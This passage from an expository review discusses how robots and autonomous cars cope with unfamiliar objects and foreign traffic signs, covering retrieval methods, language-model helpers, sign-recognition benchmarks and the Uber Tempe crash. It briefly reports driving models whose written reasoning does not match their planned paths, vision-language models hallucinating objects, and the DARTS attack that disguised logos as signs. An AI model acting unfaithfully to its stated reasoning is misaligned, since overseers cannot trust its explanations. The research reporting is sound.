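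H = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of those plans in cluster c. If ten matching scenes all lead to the same kind of movement, H is 0. If five lead to one kind and five to another, H is 1. While H is too high, the robot shows the expert the current scene and the competing behaviours and asks for a more precise statement.

Once the plans agree, the robot averages the encoded versions of the best matches and gives the result to the policy in place of the real image. Averaging makes sense only because the plans agree. If a car averaged a scene that calls for swerving left with one that calls for swerving right, the policy could drive straight ahead.

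The plans may agree because all the matches are wrong in the same way, as can happen with McAllister and colleagues' sampled pictures. The expert is the robot's main protection against this.

### Why likeness misled the robot

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the arm had to sweep recycling one way and organic waste the other. It learned from 50 demonstrations with crumpled paper and 50 with M&M sweets, and then had to sweep Doritos, a crumpled napkin and drawing pins. In the second, it learned to drop a pen and a marker into a mug, using a different grip and approach for each, from 100 demonstrations per object. It then had to do the same with a pencil, a battery and a wooden block. Each method had ten trials per object.

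*Adapting by Analogy* reports that its method's success rate with the new objects was 76% higher than the unaided policy's on both tasks. The 76% must mean percentage points, because the unaided policy could grasp the objects but failed to get them into the mug. In the sweeping task, it lined up the wiper correctly but could not tell which way to sweep.

Two other versions of the robot searched for similar images without an expert. One compared images using DINOv2, the general-purpose vision model, and swept the new objects successfully in 11 of 30 trials (36.67%). The other used the policy's own encoding and succeeded 33.34% of the time. Both failed the cup task.

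The DINOv2 search worked for the napkin because it looks like crumpled paper. The search matched it to paper, and the robot correctly swept it into the recycling. The search failed on the other two objects. Doritos belong with M&Ms because both are food, but they do not look alike. In the cup task, the new objects would only fit in from above because of their size, and their resemblance to a pen or a marker did not show this.

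Searching for similar pictures worked much better when only the background changed. After the researchers covered the table with black cloth, the unaided policy's success rate on the cup task was 90 percentage points below the expert-guided robot's. The DINOv2 search did about as well as that robot. This kind of search can therefore handle a change in appearance, but it often fails on a new thing that works like a known one.

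The comparison with the visual searches is somewhat unfair, since those searches had no help. An expert who matches Doritos with M&Ms has practically told the robot which way to sweep. The experiment shows that the right analogue is enough to make an old policy work on a new object, but the robot did not have to find the analogue itself. It also needed a lot of help, asking about Doritos an average of 5.2 times per trial, compared with 3.8 for crumpled paper, which it had trained on.

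Gupta and colleagues assume that some behaviour from training will work in the new scene, but acknowledge that a new object may require a completely new strategy. They suggest that a robot should then recognise that no recorded behaviour is relevant and ask for a demonstration. They also kept the workspace layout the same and changed only the objects and background colour. Traffic is harder because road layouts vary and other road users move while the car is deciding.

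Function alone may not be enough to choose a good analogue. *GRAFT*, another system for robot arms, looks for a known object similar in both function and shape, because shape determines where a gripper can make contact. Shape also matters on the road. Treating a crocodile as a pedestrian makes the car brake correctly, but steering around it also requires an estimate of its length.

A robot can also reuse behaviours that its policy never trained on, if engineers add them to the recordings it searches. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes an arm that trained only on opening a cabinet. When the researchers added recordings of human hands placing a bottle and closing the cabinet, the arm placed the bottle in eight of ten trials and closed the cabinet in three. Without retrieval, it kept repeating the opening movement, and it placed the bottle only once and never closed the cabinet. A driving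 company might likewise add recordings of cars reversing out of blocked tunnels, provided that its policy had learned to follow retrieved examples.

### Looking up recorded traffic

Unlike a robot arm, a moving car cannot wait for an expert's answer, but the search itself is fast enough. In *RealDrive*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) searched ten million recorded traffic situations in about 18 milliseconds.

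RealDrive uses retrieval as a starting point and lets the current scene correct it. It plans paths with a diffusion model, and at each denoising step it blends information from the two scenes:

(1 − λ) · current + λ · retrieved

The weight λ falls from 1 to 0 during planning, so the retrieved behaviour shapes the rough path and the current scene determines the details. A policy that acts on a translated image has no similar way to correct that image.

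On recorded traffic from Waymo, retrieval lowered the average collision rate of RealDrive's planned paths from 0.0043 to 0.0026, with most of the improvement in rare, dangerous situations. When the retrieved scenes were chosen at random, the collision rate rose to 0.0401, about nine times the rate without retrieval, so the planner could not recover from a bad match. RealDrive's search model was trained by planning paths, so its measure of similarity reflected what affects driving. A more general search model gave a higher collision rate of 0.0035. These tests compared planned paths with recorded traffic that could not react to them.

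Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriver-RAG*, compared visual and structural similarity as ways of matching scenes, in tests where the model drove the car on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Their system describes each scene as a graph whose nodes are vehicles, lanes, signs and signals, and whose links record relations such as one vehicle being ahead of another. The search model learns to place two scenes close together when their graphs change in similar ways over time.

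| Retrieval method | Driving score | Routes completed successfully (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14 | 66.56 |
| By visual likeness | 86.65 | 67.21 |
| By scene structure | 89.12 | 70.42 |

Visual similarity added only about one successful route, while scene structure added about eight. Zhao and colleagues explain that scenes that look alike can still require different driving, such as the same junction with a red light and with a green one. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so the small gain from visual similarity could be chance.

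Neither system solves the problem of unknown objects. RealDrive receives the positions of road users and lane lines instead of images. The graphs in VLADriver-RAG have no node for a mattress or a crocodile, so before the search begins, the perception software must either leave the object out or label it as something else, which in effect already selects an analogue.

### Language models in place of the expert

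A language model could supply the missing statement, such as "treat the crocodile as a pedestrian". A vision-language model learns from images and text, and can describe a picture or answer questions about it. Its training text covers many more things than any collection of driving recordings, including what crocodiles do.

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this idea in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. They wanted to detect familiar objects in combinations that change their function. For example, a car's software may correctly recognise a traffic light on the back of a lorry, but the light is cargo and does not control traffic, so treating it as a working signal would be wrong. The same is true of a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

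An object detector turned the camera image into a list of short descriptions twice a second, such as an object and its location. The language model text-davinci-003, which newer models have since surpassed, then reasoned about whether anything on the list could confuse the car. In the CARLA simulator, the system detected 92% of 50 anomalies, including all 15 strange objects in the next lane (such as an elephant and a boat). Two conventional methods for detecting unfamiliar input caught 30% and 48%. The count was generous because a single alert at any time while the anomaly was visible counted as a detection.

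But the system also raised an alarm on 46% of observations in ordinary scenes with traffic lights. Many of these errors came from the descriptions. In one case, the detector described a real stop sign as a picture of one on a billboard, and a car relying on that description would drive past the sign. With correct descriptions, the system flagged every anomaly, and the false alarm rate at traffic lights fell to 15%. The language model reasoned fairly well from the descriptions, but it had no access to the image, so it could not correct the detector.

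Newer systems give the model the images and ask it more specific questions. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that guiding a vision-language model through structured reasoning made it substantially more reliable than a loosely worded request did. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, ask which action the scene requires and compare the answer with what the car did. An odd scene raises no alarm if the car responds appropriately, which is close to the definition of a usable analogue.

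On 235 artificially generated clips, this method caught 77.3% of inappropriate responses, compared with 53.6% for a model that judged the video in a single step. False alarms rose from 7.2% to 12.0%. The comparison needs a movement the car has already made, so on its own it can only report a mistake. The predicted action could guide the car, but the study used it only for monitoring.

### Models that do not act on their own words

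Some driving models now combine the two jobs by writing out their reasoning and then planning a path. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested such models on unusual real scenes, including road closures, accidents and bad weather. They scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. A safe path that ignored the navigation instruction scored at most 4.

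They also extracted the actions from the written reasoning, such as "slow down and steer slightly left", and fed them to a simple model of vehicle motion. The last column of the table gives the resulting scores. The first two models produce no written reasoning.

| Model | Score of planned path | Scenes in which all stated actions matched the path (%) | Score when stated actions are carried out |
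|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 3.29 | – | – |
| DMAD | 3.52 | – | – |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 28.6 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39.1 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 38.9 | 4.10 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 43.5 | 4.55 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 15.9 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14.0 | 4.69 |

Most models that reason in words planned better than those that don't, though AutoVLA did worse than both. Across the study's ten reasoning models, the words did not match the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenes. For eight of the ten, carrying out the stated actions gave better results than following the model's own path. For example, a model might correctly write that a lane is closed and then plan a path straight into it.

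The two Alpamayo models, which planned best, were the exceptions. Their paths were better than their stated actions, and hiding the written reasoning from the part that plans the path slightly improved the scores. Most of what helps these models in unusual scenes is therefore something other than the sentences they write. This weakens the case for using such sentences as analogues, at least in the best current planners.

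Words are also a coarse way to control a car. When Wagner and colleagues converted the human expert's driving into the same short list of actions, the result scored only 5.93 out of 10. The instruction "Brake for it as you would for a pedestrian" may be right, but it doesn't specify how hard or how soon to brake. Searching by description is similarly imprecise, since a cyclist "ahead on the right" could be five metres away or fifty. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that scenes with similar descriptions can differ greatly in layout and motion, and its system compares the physical states of the vehicles instead.

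Reasoning in words takes time as well. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to tie their reasoning to visible objects that matter for the decision. Across eight models, the planned paths became more accurate, and the shorter reasoning saved an average of 0.32 seconds per frame.

To avoid the delay, a language model could draw up a list of correspondences in advance, which people could check. The car would then only need to recognise a crocodile and look it up. This would help with objects that a person or model had thought of and that the car's detector could name.

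### When a fluent description is wrong

A language model can invent objects just as an image translator can. *DriveRX* (2025) asked the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B whether an object at a certain point in a street scene was a traffic sign or a road barrier. The model answered that it was a barrier and cited its placement and structure, although no barrier was clearly visible there. The question offered only two options, which may have encouraged the mistake. Asking a model in a car which familiar thing an unknown object resembles could cause the same problem, because the question implies that a good match exists.

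The opposite mistake is to overlook that something is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested vision-language models on objects without an essential part, such as an aeroplane without engines. The models consistently described the part as present, probably because they rely on what such objects normally look like. CycleGAN and diffusion models make a similar error when they replace an odd scene with a typical one. The test did not involve driving, but a model that makes this error might describe a bridge as intact when part of its deck had collapsed.

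Even a confident answer doesn't prove that the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) cites research in which vision-language models confidently, and often correctly, answered questions about pictures they had not received. Good answers about ordinary roads may therefore come partly from general knowledge of roads, which is least useful when the scene is unusual.

Errors in a description can be harder to find than errors in a translated image. Engineers can compare a translated image with the original region by region, but a sentence mentions only a few things. If it leaves out a plank on the road, nothing in the text shows the omission. Requiring the model to give a location for every object would make it easier to check the objects it mentions, and a separate obstacle detector could look for those it omits.

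Elhafsi and colleagues' results support using both kinds of check. Their language model flagged only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while a conventional uncertainty measure flagged 80% with a similar false-alarm rate. The language model was far better at flagging familiar objects in misleading combinations.

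## Foreign traffic signs

Governments publish catalogues that show each official traffic sign and state its meaning, so an engineer can look up the Japanese equivalent of an American stop sign before a car reaches Japan. This makes foreign signs easier to translate than crocodiles or lost tyres. But a car that matches signs by appearance can still misread them, because the familiar sign that looks most like a foreign one may mean something else.

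### Similar signs with different meanings

Japan's stop sign is a downward-pointing red triangle with white lettering. In the United States and Europe, a downward-pointing triangle means give way and is usually white with a red border. A car must halt at a stop sign, but at a give-way sign it may keep rolling if nothing is coming. A car trained in America that matched the Japanese sign by its shape would slow down but drive through a clear junction without halting. If it matched the sign by its red background and white letters instead, it would correctly identify the octagonal stop sign as the counterpart.

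An image translator could make the same mistake. Many street-scene translators tend to preserve outlines, so one that redraws Japanese streets as American ones might well turn the red triangle into an American give-way sign. Sampling many pictures would not help if they all kept the triangle.

Speed limits cause a different problem because the same sign can mean different speeds in different countries. A red ring around the number 50 means 50 mph (about 80 km/h) in Britain but 50 km/h in France. A car that had learned the British meaning would drive about 30 km/h too fast in France, and one that had learned the French meaning would drive about 19 mph too slowly in Britain. Ireland changed to kilometres in 2005 and prints the unit on its signs, but Northern Ireland still uses miles, so the unit changes at the border.

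Statisticians call this concept shift, because the input stays the same but the correct output changes. A 50 in a red ring is a familiar image for both cars, so the models in an ensemble would all give the same reading, and an out-of-distribution detector would not flag it. The correct output depends on which country the car is in, and the sign often doesn't show that.

Most European countries, and many elsewhere, follow the Convention on Road Signs and Signals, which a United Nations conference adopted in Vienna in 1968. It gives each class of sign a characteristic shape and colour, such as a red-bordered circle for most prohibitions. Countries can still choose between red-bordered triangles and yellow diamonds for warnings, and between an octagon and a circle containing a downward-pointing triangle for stop signs. They may also redraw a symbol as long as they keep its essential characteristics,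 which is a sensible rule for human readers.

The United States has not joined the convention and follows its own federal manual. American speed limits appear on white rectangles with the words "SPEED LIMIT", and prohibition signs normally have a red slash through the symbol. In much of Europe, a bicycle in a red ring bans cycling without any slash, so a network that relied on the slash could miss the ban. *TSCLIP* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that China and the United States have unusual no-overtaking signs, and that stop signs in several countries, including Iran and Turkey, are written in the local language.

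### An experiment with Austrian and German signs

Austria and Germany have very similar signs, and a driver who knows one set can read the other immediately. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, tested whether neural networks can do the same. They compared both countries' current designs with a proposed Austrian design meant to be easier for people to read. The test covered 18 classes of prohibition sign and six classes of warning sign.

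Nobody had photographs of the new signs on real roads, so the researchers made images of them. They cut 14 signs out of photographs of Austrian highways and wrote software to swap in any other pictogram while keeping the original colours and perspective. Including mirrored copies, this gave 336 clean images per design. They then made 250 degraded versions of each image by adding one of ten disturbances, such as blur, noise or rain, and lowering the resolution to imitate distance. This produced 84,000 images per design, or 756,000 across three designs and three repetitions.

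The disturbances were identical across the three designs, including the pattern of the rain, so the image sets differed only in their pictograms. Maletzky and colleagues trained two types of network, one of which held the record on a standard collection of German signs at 99.66%. For each design, they trained each type separately on five levels of degradation and on all levels together. With the three repetitions, this produced 108 networks. They tested the networks on signs from cut-outs not used in training.

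The table gives the accuracy of the record-holding type, trained on all levels of degradation. The last two rows come from a smaller additional experiment in which networks learned several designs at once.

| Trained on | Current Austrian signs (%) | Proposed Austrian signs (%) | German signs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.89 | 80.18 | 83.94 |
| Proposed Austrian | – | 98.68 | 75.33 |
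| German | 82.03 | 77.35 | 98.85 |
| Current Austrian and German | 98.67 | 85.48 | 98.71 |
| All three | 98.48 | 98.30 | 98.51 |

Each single-design network misread about 1% of images of the design it had trained on and 16% to 25% of images of another design. The second type of network did slightly worse, misreading 20% to 27% of images of designs it had not seen.

Networks could still recognise most classes of sign when the design changed, but they did poorly on a few. Networks trained on German signs recognised only 1.13% of the current Austrian signs that ban trucks with trailers, and classified about 88% of them as a ban on all trucks. Networks trained on current Austrian signs classified 11.87% of the proposed new version correctly, and often mistook it for a ban on animal-drawn vehicles.

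These two errors have very different consequences. If a truck with a trailer reads the sign as "no trucks", it correctly stays out, though a truck without one would make a needless detour. If a truck with a trailer reads it as "no animal-drawn vehicles", it drives in when it should stay out. None of these signs applies to an ordinary car without a trailer, so for that car either misreading is a usable analogue. Maletzky and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy gives all these errors equal weight.

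Even on sign designs they had been trained on, the networks sometimes misclassified "no overtaking" as "no animal-drawn vehicles", though they classified at least 97.5% of the no-overtaking signs correctly. A car that made this mistake might overtake where it is forbidden.

### What the networks looked at

To find out why the networks failed, the researchers traced the networks' answers back to the pixels that contributed most to them. The networks relied mainly on the pictogram, often on only part of it, and only sometimes on the outline of the sign. For the Austrian sign that warns of a driver going the wrong way on a motorway, they made no use of the car at the top and used almost none of the arrow, because the two cars at the bottom were enough to tell this sign from the other 23.

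People read a pictogram for its meaning, but these networks had only learned to tell 24 pictures apart, and a meaningless detail can be enough for that. The Vienna rule about essential characteristics therefore gives them little protection, because a country can keep everything that matters to a human reader and still change a detail the networks depend on.

The crossing signs are a likely example. In the current Austrian design, the stripes of the pedestrian crossing are thin and disappear when the image is blurred, and networks trained on it relied on the person instead. Those networks recognised only 69.87% of pedestrian crossings and 28.93% of cyclist crossings in the proposed design, which has bold stripes. Maletzky and colleagues caution that such explanations remain speculative, and one of their results is unexplained. To humans, the proposed Austrian signs look more like the German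 ones than the current Austrian signs do, but the networks transferred better between the current Austrian and German designs.

Training on both current designs raised accuracy on the proposed one to 85.48%, still far below the score on familiar designs. These networks misclassified 93.3% of the new child-warning signs as cyclist crossings. Adding the new design to the training data solved the problem but lowered accuracy on the familiar designs by about 0.2 percentage points.

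The experiment probably overstates the danger for cars on sale today. The researchers deliberately degraded the images to bring out small differences, and they note that manufacturers usually train on signs from many countries. But the task was also easier than a car's in some ways, because each network received an image already cropped to the sign and had only 24 answers to choose from. A car has to find the sign first and recognize many more kinds. Maletzky and colleagues call commercial driver-assistance systems black boxes, so a buyer cannot use their results to predict how a particular car would do abroad.

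### Four signs that Germany does not have

Four of the 24 Austrian classes had no German version, so the researchers needed substitutes. They built two, a ban on vehicles with trailers and a weight limit for trucks, from parts of other German pictograms. They used Germany's general warning about cyclists for the Austrian cyclist crossing, and copied the Austrian pictogram for the wrong-way driver because that warning is specific to Austria.

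The substitutions made the comparison possible, but they also removed the hardest case. A classifier trained only on real German signs would have no "wrong-way driver" class and would have to output a different one. The general danger sign, an exclamation mark in a triangle, is probably the best familiar substitute. It would make a car slow down, but not keep right or avoid overtaking, which are also sensible when somebody is driving towards it. Whether the substitute is usable depends on what the driving policy does at a general danger sign.

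The copied pictogram also slightly inflated the German networks' average on current Austrian signs, because the foreign sign for that class was identical to the familiar one. Without that class, the average of 82.03% would fall by less than a percentage point.

### Tests across many countries

Larger studies use photographs of real signs. For TSCLIP, Zhao and colleagues combined ten public collections and kept 46 common categories. They trained on two collections at a time and tested on the other eight.

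Their system starts from CLIP, which converts images and sentences into lists of numbers that it can compare directly. To classify a sign, CLIP picks the category whose description is closest to the image. Training CLIP on the signs of two countries improves its performance there, but may erase general knowledge that would help elsewhere. TSCLIP therefore mixes some of the original model back in after every round of training:

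θ_new = β · θ_original + (1 − β) · θ_trained

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and β shrinks as training goes on.

After training on signs from China and Slovenia, TSCLIP averaged 76.95% on the other collections, compared with 51.94% for ResNet50, a standard image network. With training on signs from Russia and the United States, TSCLIP scored 81.38% and ResNet50 scored 65.17%. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP reached 72.30% in the first test, so most of the improvement came from CLIP's earlier training on images and text. CLIP still needed training on signs, though, and scored 19.64% without it.

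American signs were by far the hardest for models trained on signs from China and Slovenia. ResNet50 recognised 21.20% of them and TSCLIP 53.71%. That fits with the American system having developed separately, though the US collection may also be harder for other reasons.

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) published a much larger collection, TS-1M, in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*. It has about 1.27 million images in 454 categories, and roughly 293,000 of the images are altered copies of others. For the tests of foreign signs, they removed the target collection and all other images from the same region from the training data. When the target was MTSD, which contains signs from around the world, they removed only MTSD. The table shows the accuracy of three of the 19 models they tested.

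| Model | Germany (%) | Poland (%) | United States (%) | Worldwide, MTSD (%) | Average of ten targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.88 | 84.61 | 90.72 | 85.03 | 89.00 |
| ConvNeXt | 94.41 | 86.18 | 95.21 | 87.07 | 91.42 |
| CLIP | 94.32 | 97.19 | 95.45 | 90.58 | 93.51 |

These results are much better than the earlier ones. CLIP scored 95.33% on the ordinary TS-1M test, in which no region was missing from training, and only about two percentage points lower on signs from an unseen region. ResNet50's score on American signs rose from 21.20% in the earlier study to 90.72%. The two studies used different categories, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but the most plausible reason for a gain this large is the variety of the training data, because a network that has learned how twenty countries draw a pedestrian crossing is less likely to depend on a detail that only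 one of them uses.

The tests are somewhat easier than driving in an entirely unfamiliar country. Each test excludes only one region from the training data, so a model tested on German signs may still have trained on Belgian and Slovenian ones. The region is also excluded only from TS-1M. CLIP had already trained on a huge number of other images, which may well have included signs from the target country.

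### What a list of shared signs leaves out

A benchmark built from common categories cannot measure how a model handles a sign with no counterpart. The 46 categories in TSCLIP were chosen because many countries use them, which excludes a warning sign that exists only in Austria. A model could score 100% on such a test and still misclassify every country-specific sign.

TS-1M includes many signs that the shorter list leaves out. But if a category occurs only in the excluded region, the model has no training images of it. ResNet50 would almost certainly misread such a sign, even though it has an output for the category. CLIP might recognise the sign from its name. A region's overall accuracy doesn't separate these signs from the rest, and if they made up 2% of the images, misreading all of them would lower the score by only two percentage points.

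Units of speed may be missing from the test as well. TS-1M gives two signs separate labels if they differ in number, direction, vehicle type or traffic function, but it does not mention units. A limit of 50 miles per hour and a limit of 50 km/h may therefore share a label. A model could then get full marks for reading "50" on both signs, and the car would still drive at the wrong speed. The region listed for the images can also mislead. TS-1M lists one small source under "British", but its signs come from British Columbia in Canada, where limits are in kilometres per hour.

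### Why a classifier has a name for everything

The networks in these studies are closed-set classifiers, which means they must assign every image to one of a fixed list of categories. A typical network calculates a score s for each category and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the image shows. Suppose a classifier knows three signs, and a clear photograph of a stop sign scores 10 for stop, 6 for give way and 5 for no entry. The formula gives stop a probability of 97.6%. Now suppose the logo of a petrol station scores −4, −8 and −9. These low scores mean the evidence for all three signs is weak, but the formula uses only the differences between scores, which are the same as before, so the classifier again reports stop with a probability of 97.6%.

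The classifier therefore always labels a logo as some sign, though not always with such confidence. An attacker can raise the confidence. In the 2018 study DARTS, Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues subtly changed logos and other harmless images until a classifier labeled them as particular traffic signs, though a person who saw such a logo by the roadside would not find it suspicious.

The same mechanism affects genuine foreign signs. If the wrong-way warning reaches a classifier that has no such category, the classifier will still assign the highest probability to one of its familiar warnings, and that probability may be high simply because the other categories fit even worse. CLIP has the same limitation when engineers give it a fixed list of descriptions, since one description is always the closest.

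### Showing a language model the official sign

Another approach uses the sign catalogue. Gan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain Few-shot In-context Learning for Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition*, gave the official picture of each sign to GPT-4o, a model that handles images and text, and asked for a one-sentence description of its shape, colour and composition. The model then received a photograph of a real sign together with all the descriptions and chose the sign's class. The method needs no training photographs, which is useful in a country where nobody has collected any. Turning the official pictures into words also removes some of the difference between a clean drawing and a photograph of a dirty sign in poor light.

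The benefit was large in Japan and small in Germany:

| Test images | Number of images | GPT-4o with the photograph only (%) | GPT-4o with descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 100 | 88 | 89 |
| Belgium | 125 | 79 | 91 |
| Sapporo | 68 | 46 | 82 |
| Yokohama | 33 | 65 | 93 |

The model probably knew German signs well already. In Sapporo, the descriptions raised the number of correct answers from about 31 to about 56 out of 68. These samples are small, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

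Some of the Sapporo signs mark the position of the stop line or the centre line, which helps where snow covers the paint. A car that recognizes only painted lines could translate the stop-line sign into a painted stop line, even though the two look nothing alike. It could find this match from the sign's official meaning, but not from a description of its appearance.

When GPT-4o listed five possible classes instead of one, the right class was among them for 99% of the Sapporo images and all of the Yokohama images. Its single best guess was wrong for nearly one in five Sapporo signs. A car that kept all five classes could compare how serious each mistake would be before acting.

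The descriptions can be wrong. One Japanese sign has an arrow pointing straight ahead and another pointing left, but the generated description mentioned only the first, and the model mistook the sign for another. After the researchers corrected the description, the model identified the sign correctly. The model writes each description only once, so people could check the whole list before any car used it.

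*Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up method that adds a description of the surrounding scene and sentences explaining how similar signs differ. It also has the model first narrow the choice to ten candidates. Its reported accuracy was 89% in Sapporo and 85% in Yokohama, higher than before in one city and lower in the other, although the two studies may not have used the same models and images.

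In the TS-1M study, Zhao and colleagues trained CLIP on category names alone, and it reached 95.54% accuracy. When they added a description of the usual setting and the traffic rule to each name at test time, accuracy fell to 67.39%. A version trained with the longer text scored 95.81%. An engineer who adds the official meaning of a foreign sign to a CLIP model trained only on names could therefore lower its accuracy.

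### Ways to read signs abroad

The simplest way to handle different meanings is to separate what a sign looks like from what it means. Let x be the image, s the design of the sign, c the country and m the meaning. Then

P(m | x, c) = Σ_s P(m | s, c) · P(s | x)

The classifier supplies P(s | x), the probability of each design given the image. The other factor is a table that engineers can copy from the official catalogue. A red triangle pointing down means "stop" in Japan, and a 50 in a red ring means a limit of 80 km/h in Britain. Satellite positioning is usually accurate enough to identify the country, except perhaps close to a border. If the car identifies the wrong country, it will apply the wrong rules with full confidence.

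Maletzky and colleagues suggest either one classifier for all designs or a separate one for each. Their results favour the combined classifier. On each design, it scored only about 0.4 percentage points below the classifier trained on that design alone, while using the wrong separate classifier would lower the score by 15 to 23 points. The combined classifier still needs the table of meanings, because it can't learn the unit of a speed limit from pictures alone.

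The software that placed pictograms on existing photographs can produce training images of any sign in a catalogue, even before the sign is installed. Therefore, if a car misreads a Japanese stop sign, its training has a gap that its makers could have filled.

Maps can record the rule that applies at each place, so the car does not depend on reading the sign correctly as it passes. Zhao and colleagues built a small map of this kind for a 1.4-kilometre university route with 34 signs. CLIP identified each sign, and LLaVA, a model that generates text about images, wrote out the rule. LLaVA processed only eight images a second on a powerful graphics card, compared with 294 for CLIP, but that is fast enough for making a map, and people can correct the entries before a car relies on them. Since July 2024, new cars in the European Union have had to include a system that alerts drivers who exceed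 the speed limit, and manufacturers may use cameras, maps or both to determine the limit. Maps may not yet include temporary limits at new roadworks, and lorries can hide signs from cameras.

A reject option lets the classifier decline to label a sign. The threshold has to apply to the strength of the evidence, since the probabilities in the petrol-station example were the same for the logo and the real sign. Standard benchmarks do little to encourage rejection because they measure the share of correct answers and give no credit for declining. Rejection could catch the logo and the wrong-way warning, but not the French 50, which matches a British sign almost perfectly.

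A rejected sign can still be informative. In countries that follow the Vienna Convention, an unknown pictogram in a red-bordered triangle that points upwards almost certainly warns of some danger, so the car can slow down without knowing which. It would need a separate check of the outline, because the Austrian and German networks made little use of it. In Japan, a car that relied on the outline alone would again mistake the stop sign for a give-way sign.

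## Crashes that followed a wrong familiar interpretation

No published evidence suggests that any of the cars in the following crashes used an image translator, but their driving software made a similar error. It matched an unusual object or event to a category or pattern of movement it already had, much as a sign classifier gives an unknown sign a name from its list, and the car acted on the result.

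Investigators and the companies have published enough about four crashes between 2018 and 2023 to reconstruct most of what the software concluded. These crashes were chosen because they show the same error, so they are not evidence of how common it is. They leave out the times the same software handled something odd well. The companies also changed their software after each crash.

### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

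On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was driving through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (72 km/h). A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the software classified her from moment to moment.

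Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted where the object would go from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its category. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Whenever the category changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and started again. Objects in the "other" category had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path.

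| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
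| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. The car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and the braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. At 44.8 mph, the car would cover about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping, a total of 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes. It could still have stopped if it had begun braking 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was roughly 50 metres away and the software first classified her as a bicycle.

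Discarding her earlier positions made it harder for the software to detect that she was crossing, and classifying her as a bicycle also led to a wrong prediction. The "bicycle" category lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for most of that time the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Its predictions had bicycles in a traffic lane following the lane, but she was pushing hers across the road.

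At 1.5 seconds, the software classified her as an unknown stationary object and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted a collision that it could not avoid within its braking limits. Uber worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to delay braking for one second in such an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The software did not warn the operator during that second. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

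The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. If she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or hit her at a lower speed. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor management of safety risks, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

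The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

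After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed, and to consider that pedestrians might cross the road away from a crossing. It removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second person in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber's engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid. The company also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

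### The hidden front of a bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. An articulated bus has two rigid sections connected by a flexible joint. The taxi was travelling at around 10 mph (Autoblog, 2023). Cruise called the crash a fender-bender and said nobody was hurt, according to CBS News' *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* (2023).

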